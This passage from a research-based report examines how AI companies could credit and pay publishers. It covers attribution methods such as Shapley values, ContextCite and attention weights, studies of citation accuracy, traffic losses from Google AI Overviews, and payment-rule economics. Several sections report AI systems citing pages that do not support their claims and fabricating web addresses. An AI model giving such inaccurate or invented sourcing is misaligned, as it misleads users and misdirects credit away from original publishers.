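The lead example shows how this works if each page is one piece and the support scores replace the converted probabilities. The answer is worth 0 with no pages, 0.9 with A, 0.6 with B and 0.9 with both. Including A raises the average from 0.3 to 0.9, so its weight is 0.6. Including B raises it from 0.45 to 0.75, so its weight is 0.3. These calculations leave out the push towards zero. With two pages the result matches Shapley's, but with three or more it can differ. If the chatbot also retrieves the exact copy,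 each version of the newspaper's article gets 0.3 and the blog gets 0.15. The copies now earn something, but the three weights add up to only 0.75, less than the answer's value of 0.9.

ContextCite identifies the text that caused the model to write a statement, but that text may not support the statement. If the newspaper reports that four schools failed the test and the chatbot misreads this as five, ContextCite should credit the newspaper's sentence, while a method that looks for support would find none. ContextCite's result would help an engineer find the error, but a company might not want to pay for a misreading, and the newspaper might not want its name beside one.

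### Reading the model's attention

As a language model writes each word, it gives a weight to every earlier word, including the words in the retrieved pages. These attention weights determine how much information from each earlier word feeds into the new word. The company could add up the weights for each page without running the model again.

But a model has many sets of attention weights, known as heads, which do different jobs. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show this in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* with a question about an American football game. One head focused on the distances that appeared in the answer, while two others focused on seemingly unrelated text. Averaging the weights over all heads worked well for some models and badly for others.

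Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head. The researchers remove random parts of many example texts, measure the effect on the model's answers, and give each head a coefficient that helps to predict those effects. For a new answer,

score for a page = sum over all heads of (coefficient × attention that the head gives to the page)

Suppose a model has two attention heads. The first gives page A 0.6 of its attention and page B 0.2, while the second gives A 0.1 and B 0.5. Averaging the heads gives both pages 0.35. If the heads are instead weighted by coefficients of 1 and 0.1, A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.25, so the newspaper that published A gets 71% of the money.

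AT2 was about as accurate as methods that remove text for every answer, and it used several times less computation. But the company has to learn new coefficients for each model. The newspaper can't see the attention weights, so it would have to trust the company's figures for both the weights and the coefficients.

### Whether citations match the answer

Counting citations is a fair way to credit pages only if the cited pages support the answer. Xu and colleagues divided AI Overviews from March and April 2026 into 98,020 claims and checked them against the cited pages, which supported 89% of the claims. Another 7.0% appeared in none of the pages, 2.7% contradicted a page, and the pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%. The researchers didn't read the linked pages on social media and video sites, so the share of unsupported claims could be as low as about 5%.

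Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much weaker support when they put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements they could check. The health topic alone can't explain the difference, because Xu and colleagues found support for about 95% of health claims. Agnoli and colleagues also used longer questions and a stricter test. They compared each statement with the pages Google had attached to it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the same overview. The stricter test is right for a company that pays for each sentence a page supports, but a company that pays once for each page cited in the answer can tolerate some misplaced links.

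AI agents that spend longer on research have similar problems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% across systems. It also reports that 3% to 13% of web addresses were fabricated, so there would be nobody to pay for those citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy fell as the models searched more.

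Citation counts also miss pages the model used without citing. Strauss and colleagues found that Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten relevant pages and cited five. Google's Gemini models gave no clickable citation in 92% of their answers. OpenAI's models seemed to cite almost everything they read, but the researchers suspect the logs left out many uncited pages. Some of the pages in the logs may also have contributed nothing to the answers. Companies have since replaced these models.

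On identical questions, each extra page visited added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations, depending on the system. How many pages get credit is therefore partly a design choice, and this may remain true after these models are replaced. A company that owes a fee for each citation could save money by showing fewer. Strauss and colleagues want AI companies to keep a standard log of every page retrieved and cited, which would help an auditor notice if a company did this. One of the researchers, Tim O'Reilly, works at O'Reilly Media, which already pays authors when its answers use their work.

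Uncited claims remain common. In Agnoli and colleagues' tests, 20.8% of statements were factual claims with no citation. Google cited nothing in 327 of 3,481 overviews, and it was more likely to cite nothing when a poor answer could be dangerous.

### Copies and rewritten reporting

Even an accurate citation can send the money to the wrong publisher. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested eight AI search tools in 2025 and found that they cited syndicated and copied versions of articles. Perplexity often cited other sites' versions of Texas Tribune articles, according to The Decoder, and several tools sent readers to Yahoo News instead of the original publisher. Even with a licensing deal between Hearst and OpenAI, ChatGPT correctly identified only one in ten articles from Hearst's San Francisco Chronicle.

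A site that runs a syndicated newspaper article may already have paid the newspaper for it. Whether the newspaper also gets a share of the AI company's payment depends on its contract with the site, which they may have signed before such payments existed.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, show that credit can also go to a source in another language. They asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from new BBC stories in six languages. Four chatbots answered more than 90% correctly. But on the Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Paying by citation count would therefore have given Wikipedia more than any single Hindi newsroom for answers about news reported in Hindi.

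Software can find many copied articles. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) examined 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true figure is probably higher, because many of the matching articles were outside the sample. The same software linked 92% of edited reprints to their originals, but none of the rewritten articles. The local blog could therefore avoid detection by putting the newspaper's findings in its own words.

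An AI company can also do the rewriting itself. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) describes how Perplexity repackaged a Forbes story about a drone project led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Perplexity sent its version to subscribers and made a podcast from it, crediting Forbes only through small buttons marked "F".

To credit rewritten reporting, a company has to compare facts instead of wording. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index that breaks articles into single facts and comments and records which publishers carried each one, and when. When an answer uses a fact, the company looks up the publishers that carried it, including those whose pages the chatbot didn't retrieve. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which runs a content marketplace that could use such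 an index.

In a study of 1,974 searches about the Iran war in June 2026, 86.2% of the cited facts and comments each seemed to come from only one publisher when only the retrieved pages were counted. In the full index, 27.2% came from only one publisher, and the average item had 22.4 publishers. A leave-one-out test would therefore treat many pages as indispensable even though other publishers had the same information.

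The index still needs a payment rule. If 22 publishers reported the lead results, an equal split would give the newspaper about 0.4 of the nine cents. Paying only the first publisher would give it all nine. In the test, paying only the first publisher raised the share going to established news organisations from 41.9% to between 46.3% and 49.6%, but about a third of the publishers that had carried a cited item received nothing. An equal split penalises reporting that others find useful. The average news fact had 35.1 publishers and the average comment had 5.6, so each publisher's share of a news fact was much smaller.

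It is also hard to establish who published first. Only a third of the pages from established organisations had an exact publication time. One specialised site rose from 95th place under the equal split to fourth under the first-publisher rule, probably because of how its times were recorded. The index also doesn't show whether a later publisher copied a story or investigated it separately. If the newspaper blocks the company's crawler, the blog could appear to have reported the lead results first.

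### What the model already knew

None of the retrieval methods credits the texts used to train the model. To write a useful answer from the newspaper's article, the chatbot also needs information from its training, such as what "parts per billion" means and why lead is dangerous for children. That information came from textbooks, health guides and many other texts, whose authors get nothing when the company pays only for the retrieved pages.

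Patel and colleagues' full Shapley calculation excludes what the model already knew from training. It subtracts the score of an answer written without any pages, then divides the rest among the pages. If an answer from memory scored 0.2 and one written with the pages scored 0.9, the pages would share 0.7. ContextCite is designed not to credit any page for a statement that the model drew from its training.

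Crediting only the retrieved pages can leave out much of what an answer draws on, even for recent news. Without web search, the chatbots Suzgun and colleagues tested still answered 51% to 61% of the questions correctly, compared with 89% to 97% with search. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. The chatbots probably did better than that partly by ruling out unlikely options, but doing so also relies on what the models had learned.

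### Which method suits which payment

The table compares these methods with Shapley values and influence functions. MaxShapley, the faster Shapley method, scores how well each page supports each point.

| | Shapley value | Influence functions | Fetch or citation counts | Leave-one-out and ContextCite | Attention (AT2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Average value a source adds over every order | Effect of giving a training text slightly more or less weight | Visits to a page, or links in an answer | Change in the answer when text is missing | Weight the model gives to a page while writing |
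| Access required | Pages and answer for MaxShapley; retraining for exact values on training data | Model parameters and training data | Server logs or displayed links | Pages and the model; ContextCite also needs word probabilities | The model's attention weights |
| Cost | Moderate for MaxShapley; an exact general calculation doubles with each source | High | Very low | One run per page, or a few dozen per answer | Low once the company has learned the coefficients |
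| Do shares add up? | Yes | No | Yes, after dividing by the total count | Not usually | Not without scaling |
| Duplicates | Extra copies can raise an owner's share | Each copy may score close to zero | Every copy can earn money | Leave-one-out may give all copies zero; ContextCite gives them some credit | Extra copies may draw attention from other pages |
| Who can audit it | Anyone with the pages and answer, for MaxShapley | An auditor with the model and training data | Publishers can check fetches; citation totals need the company's logs | An auditor who can run the same model | An auditor with access inside the model |

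Fetch counts suit a fixed charge for access, because both sides can record them without having to decide what the page contributed. Citation counts are too easy to get wrong to determine most of a publisher's income, but they suit small bonuses for credit that readers can see.

MaxShapley is a better fit for a revenue share or a licensing pool. Its shares add up to the whole payment, and a pool could run the calculation itself if the AI company supplied the answers and the retrieved pages. The pool would still need to group copies by owner. To reward original reporting, it would also need a dated index like the one Mobius and colleagues propose.

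Leave-one-out is more useful in a negotiation. The newspaper's value of 0.3 is what the answer would lose if the newspaper withdrew its article but the blog's page stayed. An AI company has little reason to pay more than that loss is worth to it, however much the investigation cost. ContextCite and AT2 are best for auditing a sample of answers, where they could reveal pages that shaped an answer but weren't cited.

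For training royalties, influence functions may be accurate enough for large collections, but a fixed fee is safer for a single newspaper's archive.

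## What AI answers have done to readership and new writing

The case for paying sources to protect future writing depends on two claims: that AI answers keep people from visiting the pages that supply the content, and that publishers and volunteers who lose visitors write less or worse. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a newspaper could lose a third of its readers and keep publishing as before, and a website could stop getting new posts without any publisher having lost money.

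### An experiment with hidden AI Overviews

Visits to a website rise and fall for many reasons, including changes to Google's rankings. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment designed to isolate the effect of AI Overviews. The 1,065 participants were people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and each installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. The extension left Google's results unchanged for 396 of them. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

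Google produced an overview for about 41% of searches. PPC Land reports that in those searches, people who saw the overview clicked on an average of 0.37 unpaid results, compared with 0.62 for people whose overview was hidden. Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8% in their revised results. These searches ended without a visit to a website 73% of the time when the overview was shown and 54% when it was hidden, a relative increase of 34.5%. In searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved alike, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. The groups also searched about equally often, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks.

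Nearly all the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google placed more than 87% of them. Links inside the overviews received about 8% of all clicks.

Since most searches had no overview, the loss across all searches was smaller. In the April 2026 version of the paper, people clicked 0.64 times per search without overviews and 0.52 times with them, a 19% drop. If the same drop applied to the regional newspaper, which gets 100,000 clicks a month from Google, it would get about 123,000 without overviews. The extra 23,000 clicks would bring in $1,150 a month at five cents each. The newspaper would need 13 months of that income to pay for one investigation like the one into lead.

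Hiding the overviews did not make people less satisfied with Google. Both groups rated their satisfaction at about 4 out of 5 and gave similar ratings for the quality of the information and how easily they found it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert readers without a measurable benefit to users. This evidence is weaker than the click data, because someone who saved ten seconds on a few searches might not rate Google higher two weeks later.

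A third group, of 295 people, had to use Google's AI Mode. They clicked on fewer outside pages than people with ordinary Google results (0.36 per search compared with 0.53) and were much less satisfied. Many of them uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory.

The experiment did not cover phones, other countries or publishers' revenue. It also could not detect readers who had already left Google for ChatGPT.

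### Wikipedia in five languages

In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan took advantage of the gradual release of AI Overviews. Google began testing them in the United States in March 2024 and brought them to India, Indonesia, Japan and Brazil that August. In between, readers of English Wikipedia were far more likely to see overviews than readers of the Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese editions. The researchers compared 52,262 English articles with versions of the same articles in those four languages, for 146 days before the test began and 146 days after:

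effect = change in views of the English articles − change in views of the other versions

Daily views of the average English article fell from 1,458 to 1,216, a loss of 242. By the study's figures, daily views of the average article in the other languages fell from about 153 to 133, a loss of roughly 21. The English article therefore lost about 221 more views a day, or 15% of its starting figure, which is the study's main estimate.

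In percentage terms, however, the losses were much closer, at 17% of views for English articles and 14% for the others. If every edition would have lost the same percentage of views without overviews, rather than the same number, the effect is only 3.5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also report that estimate, and a third method gives 8.1%. The estimate of about 5% mentioned earlier falls between these two. They prefer 15% because a publisher's income depends on its total number of visits. But an English article had almost ten times as many readers as its counterparts, so it would normally lose more views than they would in a general decline in readership. The 15% estimate is therefore probably too high for this sample.

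English readership may also have been falling before the test began, by about half a view per article per day compared with the other editions. This could be chance, and a second check found no such decline. If the decline was real and continued, it would explain about 73 of the 221 lost views. Other features of the study make its estimates too low, because many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and only some American searches showed an overview.

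The fall was largest for articles about culture and smallest for those about science and technology, perhaps because a sentence or two is enough to say who starred in a film but not to explain how vaccines work.

### Google's objections

Liz Reid, who runs Google's search products, said in 2025 that clicks from pages with overviews were "higher-quality clicks". If overviews mainly removed pointless visits, publishers would lose little. Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often people returned to Google with the back button, how often they left a page within ten seconds or how long they stayed. The visits that overviews prevented therefore seem to have been about as valuable as the rest.

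Google also criticised the "flawed methodology and skewed queryset" of a Pew Research Center study, which found that people clicked on ordinary results about half as often when a summary appeared. Studies that compare different searches or periods do have a weakness, because factors other than overviews may explain the differences they find. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that between June 2024 and September 2025, click-through rates on searches with overviews fell by 61% for ordinary results and 68% for advertisements. But the randomised experiment found that overviews had no effect on advertisement clicks, so something else probably caused part of the fall that Seer measured.

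The objection is much weaker against an experiment that assigned people to groups at random. Google could still argue that paid volunteers are unusual, or that people will search more once they get used to overviews. The experiment lasted two weeks, which is too short to rule out the second possibility.

### Why news aggregators had the opposite effect

Publishers made similar complaints about Google News, but most research found that the service helped them. When Google News removed Associated Press stories, traffic to other publishers fell, and Spanish outlets lost visits when Google closed the service in Spain. Google News displayed headlines and links, so a parent who saw the headline "Four schools fail lead test" had to click to find out which four. An AI answer can name the schools, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan doubt that the earlier findings apply to AI answers.

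There is some evidence that an individual publisher gains from appearing in AI answers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studied large newspapers that asked AI crawlers to stay away in 2023 and 2024. Visits to their websites fell by about 7% over the next six weeks, compared with newspapers that hadn't yet done so. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and smaller publishers showed no similar fall. Few people reached news sites through chatbots at the time, so Zhao and Berman think the most likely explanation is that chatbots mentioned these newspapers less often and fewer people thought to visit them.

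These newspapers left while many rivals stayed, so the result doesn't show whether newspapers as a group would have more readers without AI answers.

### Questions on Stack Overflow

The largest recorded fall in new writing is on the programming site Stack Overflow. *Stack Overflow logged 1,442 questions in July 2026* (Fernandez, 2026) gives the yearly totals.

| Year | New questions | Change from the year before |
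|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

People asked 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, compared with 207,169 in March 2014, the site's busiest month, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

The number of questions on Stack Overflow began falling long before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* traces the decline to about 2014, and many programmers blame moderators who closed questions quickly and were harsh to beginners. But from 2016 to 2022 the number fell by only about 8% a year. At that rate, people would have asked about 1.05 million questions in 2025, nearly ten times as many as they did. The older decline therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the fall since 2022.

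The kinds of questions that disappeared also suggest that AI contributed to the decline. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Questions also shifted from topics that people had already discussed at length to less common ones, which had not happened in a comparison period from 2019 to 2022. Chatbots are best at easy questions on familiar topics, so people probably asked them those questions instead.

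Advanced questions made up a growing share of the total, but their number probably fell because the total was shrinking. If the same percentages held across the whole site, people asked about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and 2,200 in December 2025, a fall of 86%.

Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, found that people who had mainly written answers wrote fewer in the year after ChatGPT's release. People who had mainly asked questions began to answer more. Their answers became more like ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them.

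Researchers disagree about who is leaving online communities. An earlier study summarised in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) found that the decline was mainly among newer users, while experienced ones stayed active. But Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were leaving at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Both findings could be right if beginners were the first to stop asking questions and experts then left because they had fewer to answer.

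Stack Overflow's managers say that the site's knowledge has not disappeared, but that people now reach it in different ways. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company as saying that 64% of the programmers it surveyed visit less often for simple questions, but that they also report asking harder ones and using the site to check AI answers. The old answers are still there, and many of the missing questions would have repeated old ones, but old answers can't cover software that comes out next year. A programmer who solves a new problem with a chatbot usually leaves the solution in a private conversation, where nobody else can find or correct it.

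The fall in questions on Stack Overflow is poor evidence about what happens when a publisher loses income. The site's users, most of them unpaid, stopped posting questions because a chatbot could answer them. A chatbot can't replace a newspaper's reporters in the same way, because it can repeat the results of a water test only after someone has collected the water.

### Editing on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors seem to have reacted less than its readers. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared articles that resembled ChatGPT's output with articles that didn't. Among recently created articles, the similar ones lost more views and edits after ChatGPT's release, though the evidence for edits was much weaker. Among older articles, the difference in views remained, but the difference in edits was no longer statistically significant. A chatbot can give most readers the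 quick fact they want, but it doesn't remove editors' reasons for contributing, which are often enjoyment of the work or a wish to return a favour.

*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, edits to the English Wikipedia pages where volunteers set policy and organise their work fell by 22% relative to edits to articles. The number of new editors on articles' discussion pages rose by 43.5% relative to the number on the articles themselves. These figures are ratios, so they don't show whether more or fewer people were writing articles.

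### Newsrooms

Zhao and Berman looked for changes at newspapers between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the American launch of AI Overviews in May 2024. They found no sudden fall in editorial job postings, and the editorial share of all postings rose. Newspapers didn't publish text any faster. Compared with retailers' websites, newspapers added 68% more interactive elements to their pages and put more emphasis on images, perhaps because these are harder for chatbots to copy. They also added 50% more advertising and targeting software, which could help them earn more from each remaining visitor.

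This evidence is reassuring only about the first 18 months. The sample included only a few large newspapers, and job advertisements don't show layoffs. Visits from search held steady until May 2024 and then fell, although Google also changed its ranking system that August.

In May 2025 the news site Business Insider laid off about a fifth of its staff, and its chief executive cited falling traffic. But American newspapers were already closing at about two a week in 2022. Many of the closures since then would have happened without AI, so counting them cannot show how many AI caused.

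### Subscriptions and AI-written text

Some publishers can replace lost visits with subscriptions, newsletters and readers who come to them directly. The New York Times grew from fewer than 10 million subscribers at the end of 2022 to more than 12 million in 2025. A regional newspaper has far fewer potential subscribers, and some of them first find it through search. Agarwal and Sen point out that publishers turn occasional visitors into subscribers, so fewer visits today may also lead to fewer subscriptions later. Direct visits can fall too, and at the newspapers Zhao and Berman studied, they were already falling before AI Overviews arrived.

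Writing also takes less effort with AI. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) reviews research in which AI tools made contributors more productive and their answers easier to read. Detection software has found a growing share of AI-generated text in new Wikipedia articles, according to *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), and *Echoes of Automation* (2025) cites similar findings for news websites.

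The amount of new text is therefore a poor measure of how much new information people are gathering. If ten websites use AI to rewrite the article about lead, the web gains ten pages, but nobody has done any more water tests.

### From fewer readers to less reporting

The best direct evidence that losing readers discourages writers predates chatbots. The economists Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu, whose work Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite, studied the Chinese government's 2005 block of Chinese Wikipedia. Contributors outside mainland China could still edit it, but they cut their contributions by about 43% on average. But the block removed a large part of the audience at once, and many fellow editors with it, so losing 4% or 15% of readers could have a much smaller effect.

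The randomised experiment showed that AI Overviews reduce visits to websites, at least on desktop computers, but no comparable study has measured whether news organisations then do less reporting. That link remains an inference. It is reasonable, because a newspaper that loses $1,150 a month has to make up the money, and an investigation that takes three weeks and may find nothing is easy to cut. But the newspaper could also raise its subscription price, print fewer pages or let its owner absorb the loss.

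Researchers could study whether newspapers publish fewer original investigations when AI answers reduce their visits. Google shows AI overviews for some topics much more often than others, so some newspapers lose more visits than others for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. Researchers could follow newspapers with larger and smaller losses for several years and count the original investigations each one publishes.

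## Whether payment would bring forth more writing

AI Overviews cost the regional newspaper $1,150 a month if it loses 23,000 clicks and earns five cents from each. To compare that loss with what AI companies might pay, suppose that:

- AI companies fetch 300,000 of the newspaper's pages a month and all pay Cloudflare's minimum price of $0.001 a page.
- The newspaper has 250,000 visits a month from all sources, which bring in $12,500 of advertising, and Google's pilot pays it 0.1% of that. Schwartz reports that several small and midsize sites get less.
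- AI companies pay the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) $10 million a year, ILC keeps 10%, and its 3,000 members share the rest equally.

| Scheme | Income per month | Share of the loss | What would cover the whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per crawl | $300 | 26% | 1.15 million paid fetches a month, or a price of $0.0038 a page |
| Google's pilot | $12.50 | 1% | 9.2% of the newspaper's advertising revenue |
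| Pooled licence | $250 | 22% | $46 million a year paid into the pool |

All three together would return $562.50, just under half of the loss. The result depends heavily on what a visit is worth. At one cent a visit, the newspaper would lose only $230 a month, and the crawling fees alone would cover that. But Cloudflare had not named any crawler that pays, so those fees could be zero.

Google's pilot has paid some publishers far more. One received $50,000 to $60,000, which would cover this newspaper's loss for about four years. But that publisher doesn't consider the sum a large part of its business, so it is probably much bigger than a regional newspaper.

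The pool has the most room to grow. 久遠 reports a Mather Economics estimate in which the lowest rate is 15% of AI companies' revenue. At that rate, companies with combined revenue of $307 million would pay in the $46 million needed. ChatGPT's advertisements alone were earning more than three times that by August 2026, but OpenAI has no plan to share the money. A small newspaper would also probably get less than an equal share.

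### Paying for the next article

Suppose the pool did grow to $46 million and the newspaper got its $1,150 a month back. If the pool pays every member the same, the newspaper still wouldn't earn any more by testing the water in a fifth school, so the payment would give its editor no financial incentive to do it.

Dividing the pool by use gives the editor some incentive to investigate. If the investigation raised the newspaper's use in AI answers by 20%, it would add about $2,760 to a yearly payment of $13,800, but the investigation costs $15,000. The $13,800 matters to the newspaper's survival, but only the extra $2,760 is a reason to investigate. Because the pool is fixed, the extra money comes out of other members' payments. If the use of all 3,000 members' work rose by 20%, each would have paid for extra reporting and received the same $13,800 as before.

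A newspaper close to bankruptcy might still do more reporting with a flat payment, because it could keep a reporter it would otherwise lay off. A profitable newspaper could pass the money to its owners instead. A fair division of past income therefore may or may not increase reporting.

### Rules that lead sources to take part

*Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies which payment rules would lead people to contribute. All eight researchers did the work at Google, but outsiders can't tell whether Google's pilot resembles any of the rules they studied.

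In their model, a platform has a fixed budget, and each source decides whether to take part at a cost only it knows. The platform sees which sources take part and the combined value of their work, then divides the budget using a formula that treats all sources alike. A source joins if its payment exceeds its cost. The outcome is stable if no source would gain by changing its decision. The researchers assume that adding a source never makes the answers worse, but that it adds less when the platform already has many others.

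Dividing the budget in proportion to Shapley values can leave no stable outcome. The proof of this uses four sources, and the table below applies its numbers to a budget of $60,000. A newspaper's work costs $15,000, a radio station's $10,000, a magazine's $20,000 and a public broadcaster's $12,000.

| Taking part | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Newspaper, broadcaster | The radio station joins, because it would get $10,385 |
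| Newspaper, broadcaster, radio station | The newspaper now gets $14,615 and leaves |
| Broadcaster, radio station | The magazine joins, because it would get $20,500 |
| Broadcaster, radio station, magazine | The radio station now gets $9,500 and leaves |
| Broadcaster, magazine | The newspaper rejoins, because it would get $15,385 |
| Newspaper, broadcaster, magazine | The magazine now gets $19,615 and leaves |

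After the last departure, only the newspaper and the broadcaster remain, as at the start of the table. The other ten combinations of the four are also unstable. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen no matter how small the costs are compared with the budget.

This objection to Shapley payments is weaker than it may seem, because a newspaper wouldn't dismiss its reporters over a shortfall of $385. The researchers also show that if each cost is a small part of the budget and sources gradually adjust their decisions based on what they earn, the average value is at least close to half of the best possible. Still, a newsroom that hires by the year can't easily plan around a payment that keeps moving above and below its costs.

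The researchers' alternative pays each source its leave-one-out share:

payment = budget × (value of all sources taking part − value without this source) ÷ value of all sources taking part

If every source costs less than the budget, this rule always has a stable outcome, in which no source can gain by joining or leaving. To prove this, the researchers multiply the total value by (1 − cost ÷ budget) for each source taking part. This product rises whenever a source joins or leaves to its own benefit. The number of possible combinations of sources is finite, so the changes must eventually stop, though that can take an enormous number of steps.

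The rule also guarantees a minimum value. Let λ be the largest cost of any source as a fraction of the budget, and compare a stable outcome with the best set of sources whose costs fit within the budget. The best set can be worth at most

(2 − λ) ÷ (1 − λ)

times as much as the stable outcome. If no source costs more than 1% of the budget, the platform gets at least 49.7% of the best value. At 10% it gets at least 47.4%. The reason is that a source stays out only when its payment would not exceed its cost, which limits how much value it could have added. Half may sound poor, but it is the worst case, and no fixed formula that ignores costs can guarantee more.

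### Leave-one-out payments for the newspaper and the blog

In the lead example, the newspaper's article (page A) has a leave-one-out value of 0.3 out of a total of 0.9, and the local blog's account (page B) has a value of 0. The newspaper therefore gets a third of the budget, the blog gets nothing, and the AI company keeps the rest.

If the budget for answers about the town's water were $60,000, the newspaper's third would be $20,000, enough to pay for the investigation. The model predicts that the blogger would stop if writing the post cost anything, and that the newspaper would then get all $60,000. But people write blogs for many reasons, and a post that costs almost nothing may stay up without payment.

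An exact copy of A does more damage because it reduces both the newspaper's leave-one-out value and the $20,000 that depends on it to zero. The copier earns nothing from the AI company either, but could still make money from advertising on the copied page. The AI company would save money by letting its system retrieve copies.

To prevent this, the AI company would need to know that the blog post and the copy came from the newspaper's work. It could then count them as worthless without that work and give the newspaper the full budget.

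The assumption about shrinking value can also fail. If an answer needs both the newspaper's results and a government page that gives the legal limit to be worth anything, the formula would require paying each source the whole budget.

A newspaper also decides how many investigations to do, and that decision is harder to influence than whether it takes part. Anagnostides and colleagues show that when one source chooses among many possible pieces of work, the worst-case loss under any fixed formula grows in proportion to the number of pieces. If the target is instead chosen at random from a set of widely spaced values, and the source is paid only if its work reaches that target, the loss grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of that number. An editor might not commit $15,000 to meet a randomly chosen target.

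Writers can also improve their work by using AI tools that draw on other people's writing. Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Content Creation with Spillovers*, find that there may then be no stable outcome if rewards are divided in proportion to quality or all go to the best writer. They propose setting a fixed maximum share of the budget for each writer and multiplying it by a quality score for that writer's work. A newspaper with a maximum of 10% and a quality score of 0.8 would get 8% of the budget, whatever its rivals scored. The platform would keep what the writers didn't earn. This rule always has a stable outcome, but finding the best maximum shares is computationally hard.

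### Why an AI company may underpay original work

The platform in *Compensation Design* tries to get the most valuable work it can for its budget. In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) study an AI company that tries to maximize profit and is powerful enough to set the price.

In the model, each writer's work is an attempt at the right answer and contains two kinds of error. One is specific to the writer and shrinks with effort. The other, such as a fashion or prejudice, is shared by many writers. Original writers have little of this shared error, while imitators have a lot. Each extra unit of effort is harder for a writer than the last.

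Suppose each unit of an original writer's effort adds $1 of value, and h units cost the writer c × h² ÷ 2. The best amount of effort for society is h = 1 ÷ c, where the next unit costs $1. To get h units, the AI company has to offer c × h per unit, so it pays c × h² in total. Its profit, h − c × h², is highest at h = 1 ÷ (2c), half the best amount for society. The company gives up some work that is worth more than it costs the writer so that it can pay a lower price for the rest.

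The AI company cuts imitators' work by a smaller share than original work. Once it has one report of a press conference, another adds little, so each imitator would do little even in the best outcome for society. In a large market of similar imitators, each does about 79% of the best amount. Suppose the best amount is 120 hours for the reporter investigating lead and ten hours for each reporter at the press conference. The company would pay for 60 hours of the investigation and 7.9 hours from each of the others. Dai and colleagues call this the originality penalty. The investigating reporter still earns a higher price per hour, but loses a larger share of the work that would have been worth doing.

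In the paper's model, the problem grows over time. As AI improves, imitators rely on it more, and their work becomes more alike and less useful for training. The company can't tell original work from imitation when it buys, so it pays one price for both, and that price stays too low to keep original writers. If they all leave, the AI's quality reaches a ceiling that more imitation can't raise.

Dai and colleagues' remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all the writers at once, pays each one the full value of an extra unit of effort, and shares out the gains in fixed sums. They present it as a benchmark, not a finished policy. The intermediary would need to know every writer's costs and originality. ILC also bargains collectively, but it doesn't have this knowledge.

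The model also leaves out writers' other income. When their work can be used for free, the model's writers earn nothing and do no work, whereas a newspaper would still have subscribers and advertisers. So the model is better evidence of which work a powerful buyer would neglect than of how much writing would disappear.

### When payment replaces sales

Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, start with creators who do have other income. In their model, a platform such as a stock-photography site sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, along with images from an AI trained on both. The AI can match any customer's taste exactly, while each creator's work suits some customers better than others. The platform sets the prices, and creators receive a share of their own sales. A creator who earns too little leaves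 and withdraws their work from the training data.

If the platform doesn't pay for training data, it has to protect the weaker creator's sales or lose the data, so it keeps the price of the creators' work low enough to attract customers. If it has to share its AI revenue with creators, that share can keep the weaker creator on the platform even if that creator sells nothing. The platform then raises the price of the creators' work and moves customers to the AI.

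The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for creators of quality 0.6 and 0.8, assuming the AI is worth nothing without the creators' data and staying on the platform has a moderate cost.

| | Weaker creator's customers | Better creator's customers | AI's customers | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 25% | 45% | | 30% |
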